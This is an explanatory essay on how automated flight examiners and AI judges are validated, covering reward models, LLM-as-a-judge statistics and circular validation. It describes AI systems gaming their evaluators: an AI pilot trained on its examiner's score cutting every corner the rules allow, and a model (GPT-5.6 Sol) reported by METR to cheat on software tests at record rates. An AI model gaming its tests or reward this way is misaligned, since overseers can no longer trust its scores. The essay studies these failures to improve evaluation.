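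Delisle and colleagues worked with CAE, a company that makes flight simulators. Their system recorded more than 700 values from an Airbus A320 simulator at least ten times a second, far more than an instructor, who typically sits behind the pilots, can follow. Experts wrote the grading rules from the manufacturer's procedures and regulatory guidance. Writing and tuning such rules for many aircraft and training programmes is expensive, so the group combined them with machine learning. Lilla, Niggemann and Netzel plan to replace their rule-based scoring entirely with machine learning (*CPS prototype development for AI-based scenario adaptation in flight simulator training*, 2025).

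### What a pass takes on trust

The eFE's rules need approval from people with the authority and experience to judge them. Human examiners decide for themselves how much to allow for turbulence, but for the eFE, someone has to turn this allowance into a formula, and someone has to accept it as a fair substitute for an examiner's judgment.

People can turn some of that judgment into rules once they have put it into words. In the British air traffic study, a program that counted losses of separation would have missed the failures to ensure separation. A better program could predict each aircraft's path, assuming the controller gives no further instructions, and check whether the paths stay far enough apart. But a person first had to see that such a rule was needed.

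The code also has to apply the rules as written. Testers can check this with flights whose correct results are known, like those of the two pilots above. They should include awkward cases, such as an aircraft flying at 001 degrees when the target heading is 360 degrees (due north). The error is one degree, but a program that subtracts one number from the other will report 359. People would soon notice that bug because it would fail good pilots, but a bug that passes bad pilots can last much longer because candidates rarely challenge a pass.

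Aviation has a formal procedure, called tool qualification, for deciding when a program needs this kind of evidence. DO-330, a companion to the software guidance DO-178C, covers how to qualify a tool. A developer must do this if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a step that the guidance requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. For example, if engineers rely on a program to compare test results with the expected values, the developer must show that the program can be relied on for that purpose. The program needs no qualification if engineers also compare the results by hand, because they can catch its mistakes.

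DO-330 requires more evidence for tools whose mistakes could do more harm. A code generator could insert an error into the aircraft's software, while a checking tool could at worst miss one. Inserting an error is more serious, so for the most critical software a code generator needs far more evidence than a checking tool. In the simplest cases, the developer states what the tool must do and shows by testing that it does. Qualification covers a particular version and use of the tool, and it doesn't show that the requirements were right.

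DO-330 is about tools for developing software and doesn't directly cover flight examiners, but the same reasoning applies to them. The eFE wouldn't need qualifying if a human examiner reviewed every flight and reached her own verdict, but it would if nobody reviewed the flights and its verdict replaced hers. A small scoring program would be easier to qualify, and small size is also an advantage of proof checkers, which are programs that check mathematical proofs step by step.

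A rule-based examiner with correct code can still misjudge a flight if its measurements are wrong. If a pilot sets the altimeter's reference pressure three hectopascals too low, the altimeter reads about 80 feet too low, and a pilot who follows it flies about 80 feet too high. An examiner that reads the same altimeter finds no error. A simulator avoids this problem because it can supply the true altitude, but people then need evidence that the simulated aircraft behaves like the real one, because a candidate who trains in it for many hours may come to depend on something it gets wrong.

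Finally, testers can compare the program's verdicts with those of human examiners. Delisle and colleagues collected 2,154 grades that 21 instructors gave 210 pilots in simulator sessions over three years. They warn that neither the instructors' grades nor the rule-based ones are guaranteed to be accurate, and that the two may not match. A disagreement therefore doesn't show which is wrong.

High agreement with instructors can also mislead, because the pilots were qualified professionals who rarely received the failing grade. If instructors failed two flights in a hundred, a program that passed every flight would agree with them 98 per cent of the time and find none of the failures. A better comparison would include many flights with serious faults, some flown badly on purpose, and count how many of the faulty flights the program passes.

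### Training against the examiner's own score

ILS Stuttgart plans for the eFE to also send feedback to the AI pilot's deep reinforcement learning system. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward. If the eFE's scores supply the reward, training will tend to produce whatever behaviour the eFE scores highly, whether or not it is good flying.

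If the eFE rewarded low fuel use and allowed the aircraft to stray up to half a mile from its planned route, the AI pilot might learn to follow the inside edge of every bend, because that makes the flight shorter. This would raise its score without breaking any rule. But the designers meant the half-mile as room for error, and an AI pilot that uses it up on every flight has no room left for an unexpected wind.

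Suppose developers train many versions of an AI pilot and keep the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of the version's real quality and the examiner's error in judging it. If quality and error are independent and roughly normally distributed, the share of a high score's lead over the mean that comes from error is, on average, the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the scores. If that ratio is a quarter and a version scores 40 points above the mean, about 10 of those points come from the examiner's error.

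A second examiner with unrelated errors would put this version about 30 points above average. An examiner that made the same errors would again put it 40 points above. Reinforcement learning may inflate the score more than this, because it keeps changing the AI pilot in whatever direction raises the score instead of just picking from finished versions.

European rules limit how far human examiners may test their own students, mainly because of the examiner's interest in the result. That concern doesn't apply to the eFE, but its training and testing roles are more closely linked than a human examiner's. The same rules could shape the AI pilot's behaviour throughout training and then be used to judge whether that behaviour is acceptable. In DO-330's terms, the eFE can then introduce errors into the AI pilot through its scores, as well as fail to detect them. This is a reason to demand stronger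 evidence for it than for an examiner that only tests.

The eFI adds to the problem if it uses the same scenario files as the eFE. Suppose a scenario contains the wrong procedure for recovering from a stall. Even if all three programs work as designed, the eFI demonstrates that procedure, the AI pilot learns it, and the eFE gives the pilot full marks because the flight matches the targets in the file.

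The eFE's feedback can still be useful for training, because students need to know what they did wrong and a program can show them after every flight at little cost. The double role also matters less in a research project than it would in licensing, where the final verdict should come from an examination that was not used in training.

### A separate, hidden examination

The simplest version keeps the eFE's rules and uses scenarios the AI pilot has never flown. This would expose an AI pilot that had memorized the training scenarios, but not one that cuts corners in ways the rules allow. Finding that fault takes an examiner with different rules, preferably written by different people.

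*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests language models on emergency procedures in simulated cockpits of two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the Piper PA-44-180. Its developers turned the aircraft's handbooks into 73 tasks. The model receives an instruction but doesn't see the criteria used to judge its work.

Some criteria are goals for the end of the task, such as the final positions of the controls. Others concern conditions inside the simulated aircraft that arise only if the model has carried out the right actions, so setting the switches to their final positions isn't enough. The developers mark certain goals as critical, and if the model misses any of these, the procedure has failed in its essential purpose. The 259 safety constraints apply to everything the model does throughout the task. For example, a constraint could catch a model that leaves the fuel on during an engine fire and turns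 it off just before the end.

It is easier to hide criteria during a test than to keep them hidden permanently. If developers learn after each attempt which criteria their system missed, they can adjust it until it passes, and the hidden examination gradually becomes part of the training. Limiting attempts and keeping reports brief would slow this down, but developers would learn less about what to fix. Once the tasks are public, they can also enter the training data of later models.

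A hidden examination also can't correct mistakes that it shares with the training. If both use the same simulator, both miss the same faults in it. If the people who wrote the two sets of rules share a mistaken belief, the examination can't correct that either.

### Faulty coding tests

SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, provides large-scale evidence of how long written rules can stay wrong. An AI system receives a description of a problem and changes the project's code, and a program then runs tests to check whether the change works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after trying to remove faulty tasks from an earlier version, and AI companies widely used it to report their progress.

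Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the set was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6 per cent of the set, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. At least 16 per cent of the whole set was therefore faulty. Contamination can raise the total score by producing false passes, while faulty tests lower it by failing systems that solved the task, so the score can look plausible even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

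OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of its tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. The ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the set after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

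*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the full set, which found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests required the exact names used in the original programmers' code, which a system could only guess or reproduce from memorised code. The auditor reported this to the set's maintainers and got no reply. This estimate may differ from OpenAI's partly because auditors also have to decide what makes a task fair, and their standards can differ.

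OpenAI has an interest in this finding because tests that reject correct answers lower its models' scores, but the independent audit supports the main result. The tests were at least explicit enough for auditors to identify the faulty ones, which would be harder with an examiner whose criteria nobody had written down. Even so, the faults lasted a long time in some of the industry's most closely watched tests, and a flight examiner's rules would probably have far fewer readers to notice mistakes.

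### Three scores for one model

Sometimes an examiner's result depends on a question that can't be answered from the test data. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, met this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks. METR estimates a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a human would need, so the time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

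METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. R&D World gives the three results:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
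| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

Each way of handling the cheating attempts has a drawback. Counting them as failures is reasonable because the model didn't do the task as intended, but it might have succeeded without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it may be unable to do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving them out discards data from some of the most informative tasks. Long tasks were already scarce, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

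METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. All three also depend on METR's ability to detect cheating, since a success achieved by undetected cheating counts as an ordinary one. METR's standard rule had been a reasonable convention for models that seldom cheated, for which the choice between the three treatments would have changed the result much less. With Sol, the highest estimate was at least 23 times the lowest.

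## AI-based instructors and examiners

A rule-based examiner checks only what someone has thought to write down. When the list of rules would be too long, or nobody can state the rule exactly, developers use a trained model instead. People can't read the model's criteria the way they read a rule, so confidence in the examiner has to come mainly from testing its verdicts.

### Where written rules run out

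The most practical reason for the change is the work of writing the rules for an automated flight instructor. *Creating a Scalable Virtual Flight Instructor Using Large Language Models* (Sullivan, Tauzer and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers and expert pilots write these rules over several rounds, because the engineers usually know too little about flying and the pilots too little about the simulator. The rules for one manoeuvre then need variants for different aircraft, weather, equipment faults and airspace. Twenty manoeuvres on ten aircraft, each in five kinds of weather and with five possible faults, already make 5,000 combinations.

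Other skills are hard to put into rules. A limit on control movements, for example, captures only part of the airmanship that European examiners have to judge. Developers of language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, had similar trouble grading answers to open-ended questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) calls it "extremely challenging" to devise a rule-based program for grading such answers. The researchers instead showed another language model a question and two answers and asked it which answer was better.

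Human examiners could do this work, but they are slow and expensive, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that their disagreements make results hard to reproduce. (The British instructors' rankings of air traffic runs had a mean correlation of only 0.59.) A trained model can apply one standard to every candidate, but if it learned from examiners who disagreed, it may apply a standard that none of them holds.

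### Lockheed Martin's flight instructor

Sullivan's team at the defence company Lockheed Martin built an instructor that draws on manuals instead of scripted rules. A student flies a manoeuvre in a simulator, which records more than 600 variables about 30 times a second. That is too much for a language model to process at once, so the system keeps one reading every two seconds. A language model picks the relevant documents from a collection of Cessna manuals and FAA handbooks, then chooses which variables matter for the manoeuvre. It then works out the limits from the documents and grades the student. To support a new aircraft, developers add its manuals.

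The team tested several versions on one take-off and one landing in a simulated Cessna 172, running each version 70 times on each flight. The testers knew what the pilot had done wrong, such as taking off without flaps. An ordinary script marked the output, giving 15 points for finding the right document and up to four for each variable: one for choosing it, one each for lower and upper limits within 10 per cent of the true ones, and one for deciding correctly whether the student had stayed inside them. The best version averaged 71.16 per cent.

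That figure probably overstates how well the system graded. If a flight has 15 relevant variables, the maximum is 75 points, and a system that always finds the right document gets 15 of those points for doing so. It then needs only 64 per cent of the points for the variables to reach 71 per cent overall.

Many of the errors were ones a correctly written rule-based program doesn't make. The documents gave a speed range of 0 to 120 knots, but in one case the system set the upper limit at 65, a number that appeared nowhere in them. It also confused descents with climbs and misjudged whether values were within limits. Giving it ready-made minimums, maximums and averages hardly changed the score. (The published example of these statistics gives a maximum of 108 knots for readings that include 111, but the error may be in the paper, not the program.) Sullivan and colleagues worry most about the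 invented limits, because a student pilot may not notice them.

Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but two flights are too few to show how any version would do on others. The test also reintroduced written rules, this time for judging the instructor, because people had to write a marking scheme for each flight. The team found that this limited how far it could extend the testing, so it was looking into using a language model to judge the instructor's output. It had collected one expert pilot's assessments of recorded flights but had not yet compared its system with human instructors.

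### Supervising without grading

Checking for cheating is a narrower task than judging competence. In June 2025, Germany's aviation authority, the LBA, approved a procedure in which an AI system supervises online theory examinations for drone pilots. According to heise online's *Drone certificates*, a human examiner previously watched each candidate through two webcams, but the new procedure needs only one. The system takes a reference picture of each candidate and marks video sequences in which the candidate often looks away or speaks. An LBA-certified examiner then reviews the marked sequences, and candidates can fail because of them. Software scores the answers separately.

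The AI system therefore never decides whether someone knows enough to fly a drone. Human review protects candidates from false alarms but does little to catch cheating that the system misses, because the examiner sees only what the system has marked. If a candidate reads answers from a hidden screen and the system marks nothing, nobody looks at the recording. The authority could estimate how often this happens by having examiners review a random sample of unmarked recordings, with some staged cheating among them.

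*Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour for AI-written exam questions. Its "traffic-light" scheme certifies some questions automatically, sends others to a human reviewer and rejects the rest. The scheme's worst mistake would be to certify a bad question automatically, since no reviewer has to read it.

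### Human preferences as a training signal

An AI-based examiner gets its standards from training, so it matters who supplied the training signal and what mistakes they made. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known early method, which OpenAI used to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. They wrote sample answers to prompts, which a language model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. The developers used these rankings to train a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Finally, the reward model scored new answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to score higher. This step used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels,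 so the reward model replaced the contractors as an automated examiner.

Random mistakes by the labellers do limited harm, because a reward model trained on thousands of choices can average out much of the noise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers who chose between two summaries agreed with each other, and with the researchers, 72 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The majority choice of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time. This is roughly what we would expect if everyone, researchers included, independently made the right choice 83 per cent of the time. Two such people agree with probability 0.83² + 0.17², or 72 per cent, and a majority of three agrees with a fourth person about 78 per cent of the time.

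These figures can't reveal a mistake that labellers and researchers share, such as a preference for summaries that sound confident. The reward model would learn that preference too, and training would reinforce it. Testing with the same labellers won't expose the problem either, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls such a test "perilous" because it shows only that the model has learned to satisfy those people. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also asked labellers who had produced no training data, and these labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original ones. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of individual labellers, but it doesn't rule out a preference that most people share.

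### AI feedback and written principles

Human labels take time to collect, and developers may need new ones whenever they change what they want from a model. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained a model to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. People wrote a short list of principles, and a language model, instead of human contractors, used them to choose between answers.

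Human judgment enters this method through the principles and through whatever the judging model learned from people earlier. A badly worded principle can push every comparison that relies on it in the same direction, whereas a human labeller's mistake affects only one. Using fewer principles reduces the risk of bad wording but leaves more room for the model's own errors. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested a single aim, doing what is "best for humanity", and found that this discouraged bad traits almost as well as principles that targeted them. The paper acknowledges the drawback that an opaque model then settles important moral questions.

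By 2026, developers could choose from several kinds of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback, answers that a program can check (mostly in mathematics and coding), and *rubrics*, which break quality down into criteria that a language model judges one by one. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work in which combining checkable answers with rubrics gave better results than using either alone.

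In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model writes the criteria for a task and another marks each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The score is the weighted average Σ*w*ₖ*a*ₖ / Σ*w*ₖ, where *a*ₖ is the mark for criterion *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight. For example, a rubric for a question about engine failure might give a weight of 2 to the correct glide speed and 1 each to clarity and brevity. A clear, brief answer with the wrong speed would then score 0.5, the same as a long, unclear one with the right speed. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) limits such trade-offs by ranking answers first on how many hard rules, such as word limits, they satisfy, and using softer qualities only to break ties.

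People can be several steps removed from these scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained its judging model on the verdicts of several leading language models, using the median verdict for each criterion. Taking the median removes an error made by one model but not an error shared by most of them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) used no human preference data in training, but people preferred the trained model's creative writing to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the writing improved by readers' standards, but it doesn't show that the individual scores during training were right. Readers are also poorly placed to make the same check on something like medical advice.

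### Testing an AI-based examiner

In *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors*, Thomas, Kamikazi and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader of written answers by trainee mathematics tutors. Two experts independently graded 40 answers from each of six lessons, then resolved their disagreements to produce the reference grades.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between Gemini and the reference judgments ranged from 0.41 to 1.00, depending on the lesson and the type of question, a spread that an average would not have shown.

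On transcripts of real tutoring sessions, kappa was sometimes 0 even though Gemini and the experts mostly agreed. This can happen when almost all cases belong to one class, because a program that always chose that class would also agree with the experts most of the time.

The test cases for an examiner, like the hidden exercises for a candidate, have to be *held out* from its development. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so that no customer's prompts were in both the training set and the test set. A flight examiner would need a similar split by pilot, and preferably by aircraft and airport too. Otherwise, it might do well on the test because it had already seen the same pilots' habits in training.

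Reference judgments need checking as well. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 sets of code, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that most of its agreement figures therefore measure agreement with another model. Even fully human references are of limited use where people disagree, and *Judging the Judges* (2024) notes that people often disagree about the complex answers that developers most want to judge automatically.

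### How 95 per cent agreement can hide a dangerous failure

Suppose testers try an AI-based flight examiner on 1,000 recorded flights, and it gives the correct verdict on 950. In 20 of the flights an engine fails, and all 20 pilots respond in a way that could kill them.

| | Routine flights | Engine failures | All flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Flights that should fail | 100 | 20 | 120 |
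| False passes | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| Good flights wrongly failed | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Agreement with reference | 96.7% | 10% | 95% |
| False-pass rate | 5% | 90% | 19% |

The false-pass rate is the share of flights that should fail but that the examiner passes, out of all flights that should fail. The overall rate of 19 per cent is a warning, but it doesn't show where the problem lies. Dividing the 23 false passes by all 876 passes instead gives less than 3 per cent, which sounds reassuring. Only the separate column for engine failures shows that the examiner is nearly useless at judging them.

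Testers also need enough cases of each type. An examiner that caught all 20 bad responses in a test could still have an underlying false-pass rate of up to 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 flights with bad responses and no misses, and testers would have to stage most of these flights in a simulator.

Such differences occur in practice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that LLM judges behaved very differently on mathematics and biology questions. Yet according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat a model's verdicts as the truth or correct them only by rules of thumb.

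### Combining human and machine verdicts

Reference judgments are expensive, so testers would like to replace most of them with machine verdicts. *Prediction-powered inference* is a way to do this when estimating a rate, such as the share of flights that an AI pilot completes safely. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method from older methods for sample surveys. It works without assuming that the machine is accurate.

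Suppose the AI-based examiner judges 100,000 simulated flights and passes 92 per cent of them. Human examiners and the AI-based examiner both judge another 1,000 flights, drawn at random in the same way. On these, the machine passes 93 per cent and the humans pass 90. The machine's pass rate is about 3 points too high, so the estimated true rate is 92 − 3 = 89 per cent. In general, the estimate is the average machine verdict on the large set plus the average difference (human minus machine) on the small one.

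The estimate is most precise when the two verdicts usually match, because the difference then varies little from flight to flight. If they rarely match, the machine verdicts add more noise than information. Later versions therefore multiply the machine verdicts by a weight, λ, which shrinks towards zero as the verdicts become less useful. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that for any fixed λ, the estimate stays unbiased even if the machine is biased.

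Researchers now use the method widely to evaluate language models. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the method's confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should and were roughly a third as wide as those from an older correction that uses the judge's estimated error rates.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the estimated rate but not the individual verdicts. In the invented test, the 18 pilots who mishandled an engine failure would keep their passes. The method is therefore better suited to an AI pilot, which can fly thousands of test flights, than to a person who takes one examination.

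### The factor-of-two limit

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on how much human labelling such methods can save. They focused on new models that may be better than any model available to judge them. Their theorem assumes that human and machine verdicts are both yes or no, that testers choose the cases for human labelling at random, and that the estimate is unbiased.

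Let ρ be the correlation between human and machine verdicts. However many machine verdicts the testers collect, combining them with *n* human labels gives at most the precision of *n*/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference with the best λ comes as close to this limit as any method can. Dorner and colleagues showed that ρ² is at most one half if the machine agrees with the reference judgments at least half the time but no more often than the candidate succeeds. In that case, machine verdicts can at most double the effective number of human labels.

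A good candidate rarely fails. Suppose an AI pilot succeeds on 90 flights in 100, and its examiner judges 90 in 100 correctly. The examiner makes 10 errors, as many as there are failed flights. At best, it catches all 10 failures but also fails 10 good flights, so half of its failing verdicts are wrong. The testers still need many human labels to find out how many of these verdicts are correct.

Suppose the testers want the precision that 1,000 human labels would give on their own, which is about ±1.9 percentage points for this pilot. The saving depends on which errors the examiner makes:

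| Errors per 1,000 flights | ρ² | Worth of each human label | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 false passes, 100 good flights failed | 0.44 | 1.80 | 556 |
| 10 false passes, 90 good flights failed | 0.39 | 1.64 | 610 |
| 50 false passes, 50 good flights failed | 0.20 | 1.25 | 802 |

All three examiners are right 90 per cent of the time, so their accuracy alone doesn't determine the saving. The number of labels falls towards 500 only as the pilot's success rate and the examiner's accuracy both approach 100 per cent. The saving also shrinks when the pilot is much better than the examiner. If the pilot succeeds on 99.9 per cent of flights and the examiner is right on 95 per cent, the testers need at least 981 labels, even if the examiner catches every failure.

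In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations in which each human label was worth less than 1.25 labels when ρ² was below about 0.2, as the formula predicts.

Dorner and colleagues also found that the pattern of a judge's errors can matter more than their number. When they used the answers of a model with 79 per cent accuracy as the answer key, the ranking of ten leading models changed a great deal. A simulated judge that was right only 60 per cent of the time but made random errors kept the ranking almost intact.

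### When the limit does not apply

Judging a task can be much easier than doing it. An examiner who reviews a recorded landing has time to think and doesn't have to control the aircraft in a gust. If the examiner makes only a fraction ε of the candidate's errors, Dorner and colleagues' ceiling rises to 2/ε. With half as many errors, 250 human labels might replace 1,000, and with a tenth as many, 50 might be enough.

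Flight examiners may well make errors less often than student pilots do. It is harder for an examiner to be more reliable than a good AI pilot. If the pilot fails once in 1,000 flights, the examiner has to be wrong less than once in 1,000 verdicts, and showing that level of accuracy would take thousands of reference judgments.

Testers can also have people review mainly the flights that the AI-based examiner fails or scores near the limit, instead of choosing flights at random. This may find more real failures for the same effort. But people still have to review some of the flights that passed clearly, or false passes will go unnoticed, like unmarked cheating in the German examination.

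None of these methods can correct an error that the human examiners also make. If the human and AI-based examiners overlook the same fault, their verdicts match and the measured correction is zero. Collecting more machine verdicts then only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong answer.

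## When validation is circular

People often call a validation circular when one AI system passes another, but they use the word for two different defects. A validation is *strictly circular* if the evidence for an examiner's reliability comes from that examiner. It merely *lacks independence* if the evidence comes from elsewhere but is likely to contain the same errors. Such evidence can still be useful, depending on how much the errors overlap.

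The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* illustrates strict circularity with the philosopher Jonathan Vogel's story of Roxanne, who has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge is accurate. She reads "full" on the gauge, concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. The gauge in the story is reliable, but one stuck on "full" would have produced the same perfect record, so the record is no evidence of reliability. An examiner's credentials can be tested the same way, by asking whether they would look any different if the examiner were bad.

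Even a strictly circular check can expose an examiner that makes random errors. If the examiner passes a recorded flight on Monday and fails the same recording on Tuesday, one of the verdicts must be wrong. But the check won't expose an examiner that makes the same mistake every time, because its verdicts will be consistent.

The philosopher Barnett treats circularity as a special case of a wider fault, relying on a source without reason to trust it. In his view, if Roxanne has no reason to trust her gauge, she shouldn't even use it to judge how much fuel she has. By the same reasoning, if nobody has validated an examiner, its passes for pilots are as doubtful as a pass it gives itself.

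### Four arrangements

A system that certifies itself can get an inflated score, as a simulation with search engines shows. UMBRELA uses a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) simulated what would have happened in a 2024 competition if every system had ordered its results by UMBRELA's grades and the organisers had scored them against the same grades. Twelve systems scored above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Scored against human judges' grades, the same twelve got between 0.68 and 0.72.

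This is strictly circular, because UMBRELA's grades would match themselves however bad they were. The grades were quite good, and ordering the results by them also improved the systems by the human judges' standards. UMBRELA was useful as part of a search system, but it couldn't measure systems that contained it.

Two systems can also certify each other. If two companies each build an AI-based flight examiner and validate it only against the other's verdicts, the validation is as circular as if each examiner were checked against its own. Atomic clocks partly work this way. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, describes how the world's reference time is a weighted average of many clocks, with more weight given to those that matched earlier averages. This favours clocks that agree with each other, so it would not reveal a drift they all shared. Timekeepers therefore also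 calibrate them against special caesium clocks tied to the physical definition of the second.

If the candidate and examiner are derived from the same model or data, the validation usually lacks independence but isn't strictly circular. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a judge based on one of OpenAI's GPT models that grades clinical text written by another. The judge may give high marks to text containing errors that GPT models fail to recognise. The validation need not be circular, because a hospital could have checked the judge against doctors' verdicts. But if that check used text written by people, it would probably overstate how well the judge grades text written by related models.

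A result can be distorted even when the system's grader only resembles the evaluator. Clarke and Dietz also describe a system that a team entered in the real competition to exploit this weakness. It ranked its results using a language model that graded passages much as UMBRELA does. The system came fifth by UMBRELA's grades but 28th by the human judges'.

Finally, the reference judgments used to validate a machine examiner may themselves come from the same kind of machine. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) mentions a large test collection for search systems that researchers built by adding labels from a language model to existing collections. Using those labels to test the model that wrote them would be strictly circular. A test of a different language model would avoid that but still lack independence, because it would measure agreement between two models, which may be higher than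 either model's agreement with people.

Developers may create one of these arrangements without noticing. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which presents a method for grading machine-written reports, warns that circularity can arise by accident when a system and its judge use the same underlying model or a similar prompt.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that any use of one language model to judge another's output is circular by construction, and that neither better models nor calibration can fix this. That seems too strong. By the same reasoning, it would also seem circular for one doctor to review another's diagnosis. Testers can compare a judge's verdicts with measured outcomes, such as whether an aircraft stopped before the end of the runway. An unreliable judge would do badly on that comparison, so a good result is evidence that the judge is reliable.

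### The argument in premises

A pass from a system of the same kind can be worthless even without strict circularity. The argument runs as follows:

1. A pass is evidence that a candidate lacks a fault only if a candidate with the fault is less likely to pass than a sound one.
2. For faults inside a shared blind spot, there is no such difference.
3. AI systems of the same kind share blind spots.
4. Therefore, a pass from an examiner of the candidate's own kind is no evidence that the candidate lacks those faults.

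Premise 1 follows from Bayes's rule. After a candidate passes, the odds that it is faulty equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio P(pass | faulty) / P(pass | sound). If the ratio is 1, the pass doesn't change the odds. This holds for any examiner, human or machine.

Premise 2 is true by definition if the blind spot is complete, but an examiner may catch some of the faults in a class that it usually misses. A pass is then weak evidence instead of none. The premise also holds only if faults inside the blind spot are unrelated to faults outside it. Careless training might leave an AI pilot with both an invisible fault and a visible one, such as drifting off altitude. The examiner would fail many such pilots for the drift, so a pass would be indirect evidence against the invisible fault. This evidence is weaker for a well-trained candidate, because its developers have probably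 removed the visible faults already.

In other cases, premise 2 understates the problem. An examiner who learned the wrong way to recover from a stall may fail pilots who do it correctly. Suppose 20 per cent of pilots have learned the wrong recovery, and the examiner passes all of them but fails half of the others. Out of 100 pilots, 20 pass with the wrong recovery and 40 with the right one. The chance that a pilot has learned the wrong recovery is therefore 20 per cent before the exam and 33 per cent after a pass.

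*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect when it used one model's answers to mark other models. This made less accurate models look better than they were, partly because wrong answers counted as correct when the judge had made the same mistakes, and made models more accurate than the judge look worse. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) points out that human reference judgments have this limit too, since a system that is better than the reference judgments loses marks wherever it correctly disagrees with them.

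Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and "the same kind" is vague. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that language models gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*). This supports the premise for similar models, but it is harder to say how different a model has to be before the problem disappears.

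Using another company's model is a common precaution, and *DoGMaTiQ* relies on it. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that judges from different providers also tended to make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a different type of judge, but could not determine whether the cause was shared training, ambiguous grading criteria or something else.

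Blind spots can also come from what an examiner is shown. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a judge misses defects when it can't see the evidence for them. Two unrelated examiners that read the same faulty altimeter will therefore miss the same error. Conversely, of two models from one family, one may pick up a fault in later training that the other lacks. Premise 3 would be more accurate if it said that systems share the blind spots that a common cause has given them. Systems of the same kind are likely to share such causes, but investigators still have to look for them.

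### How much a pass is worth

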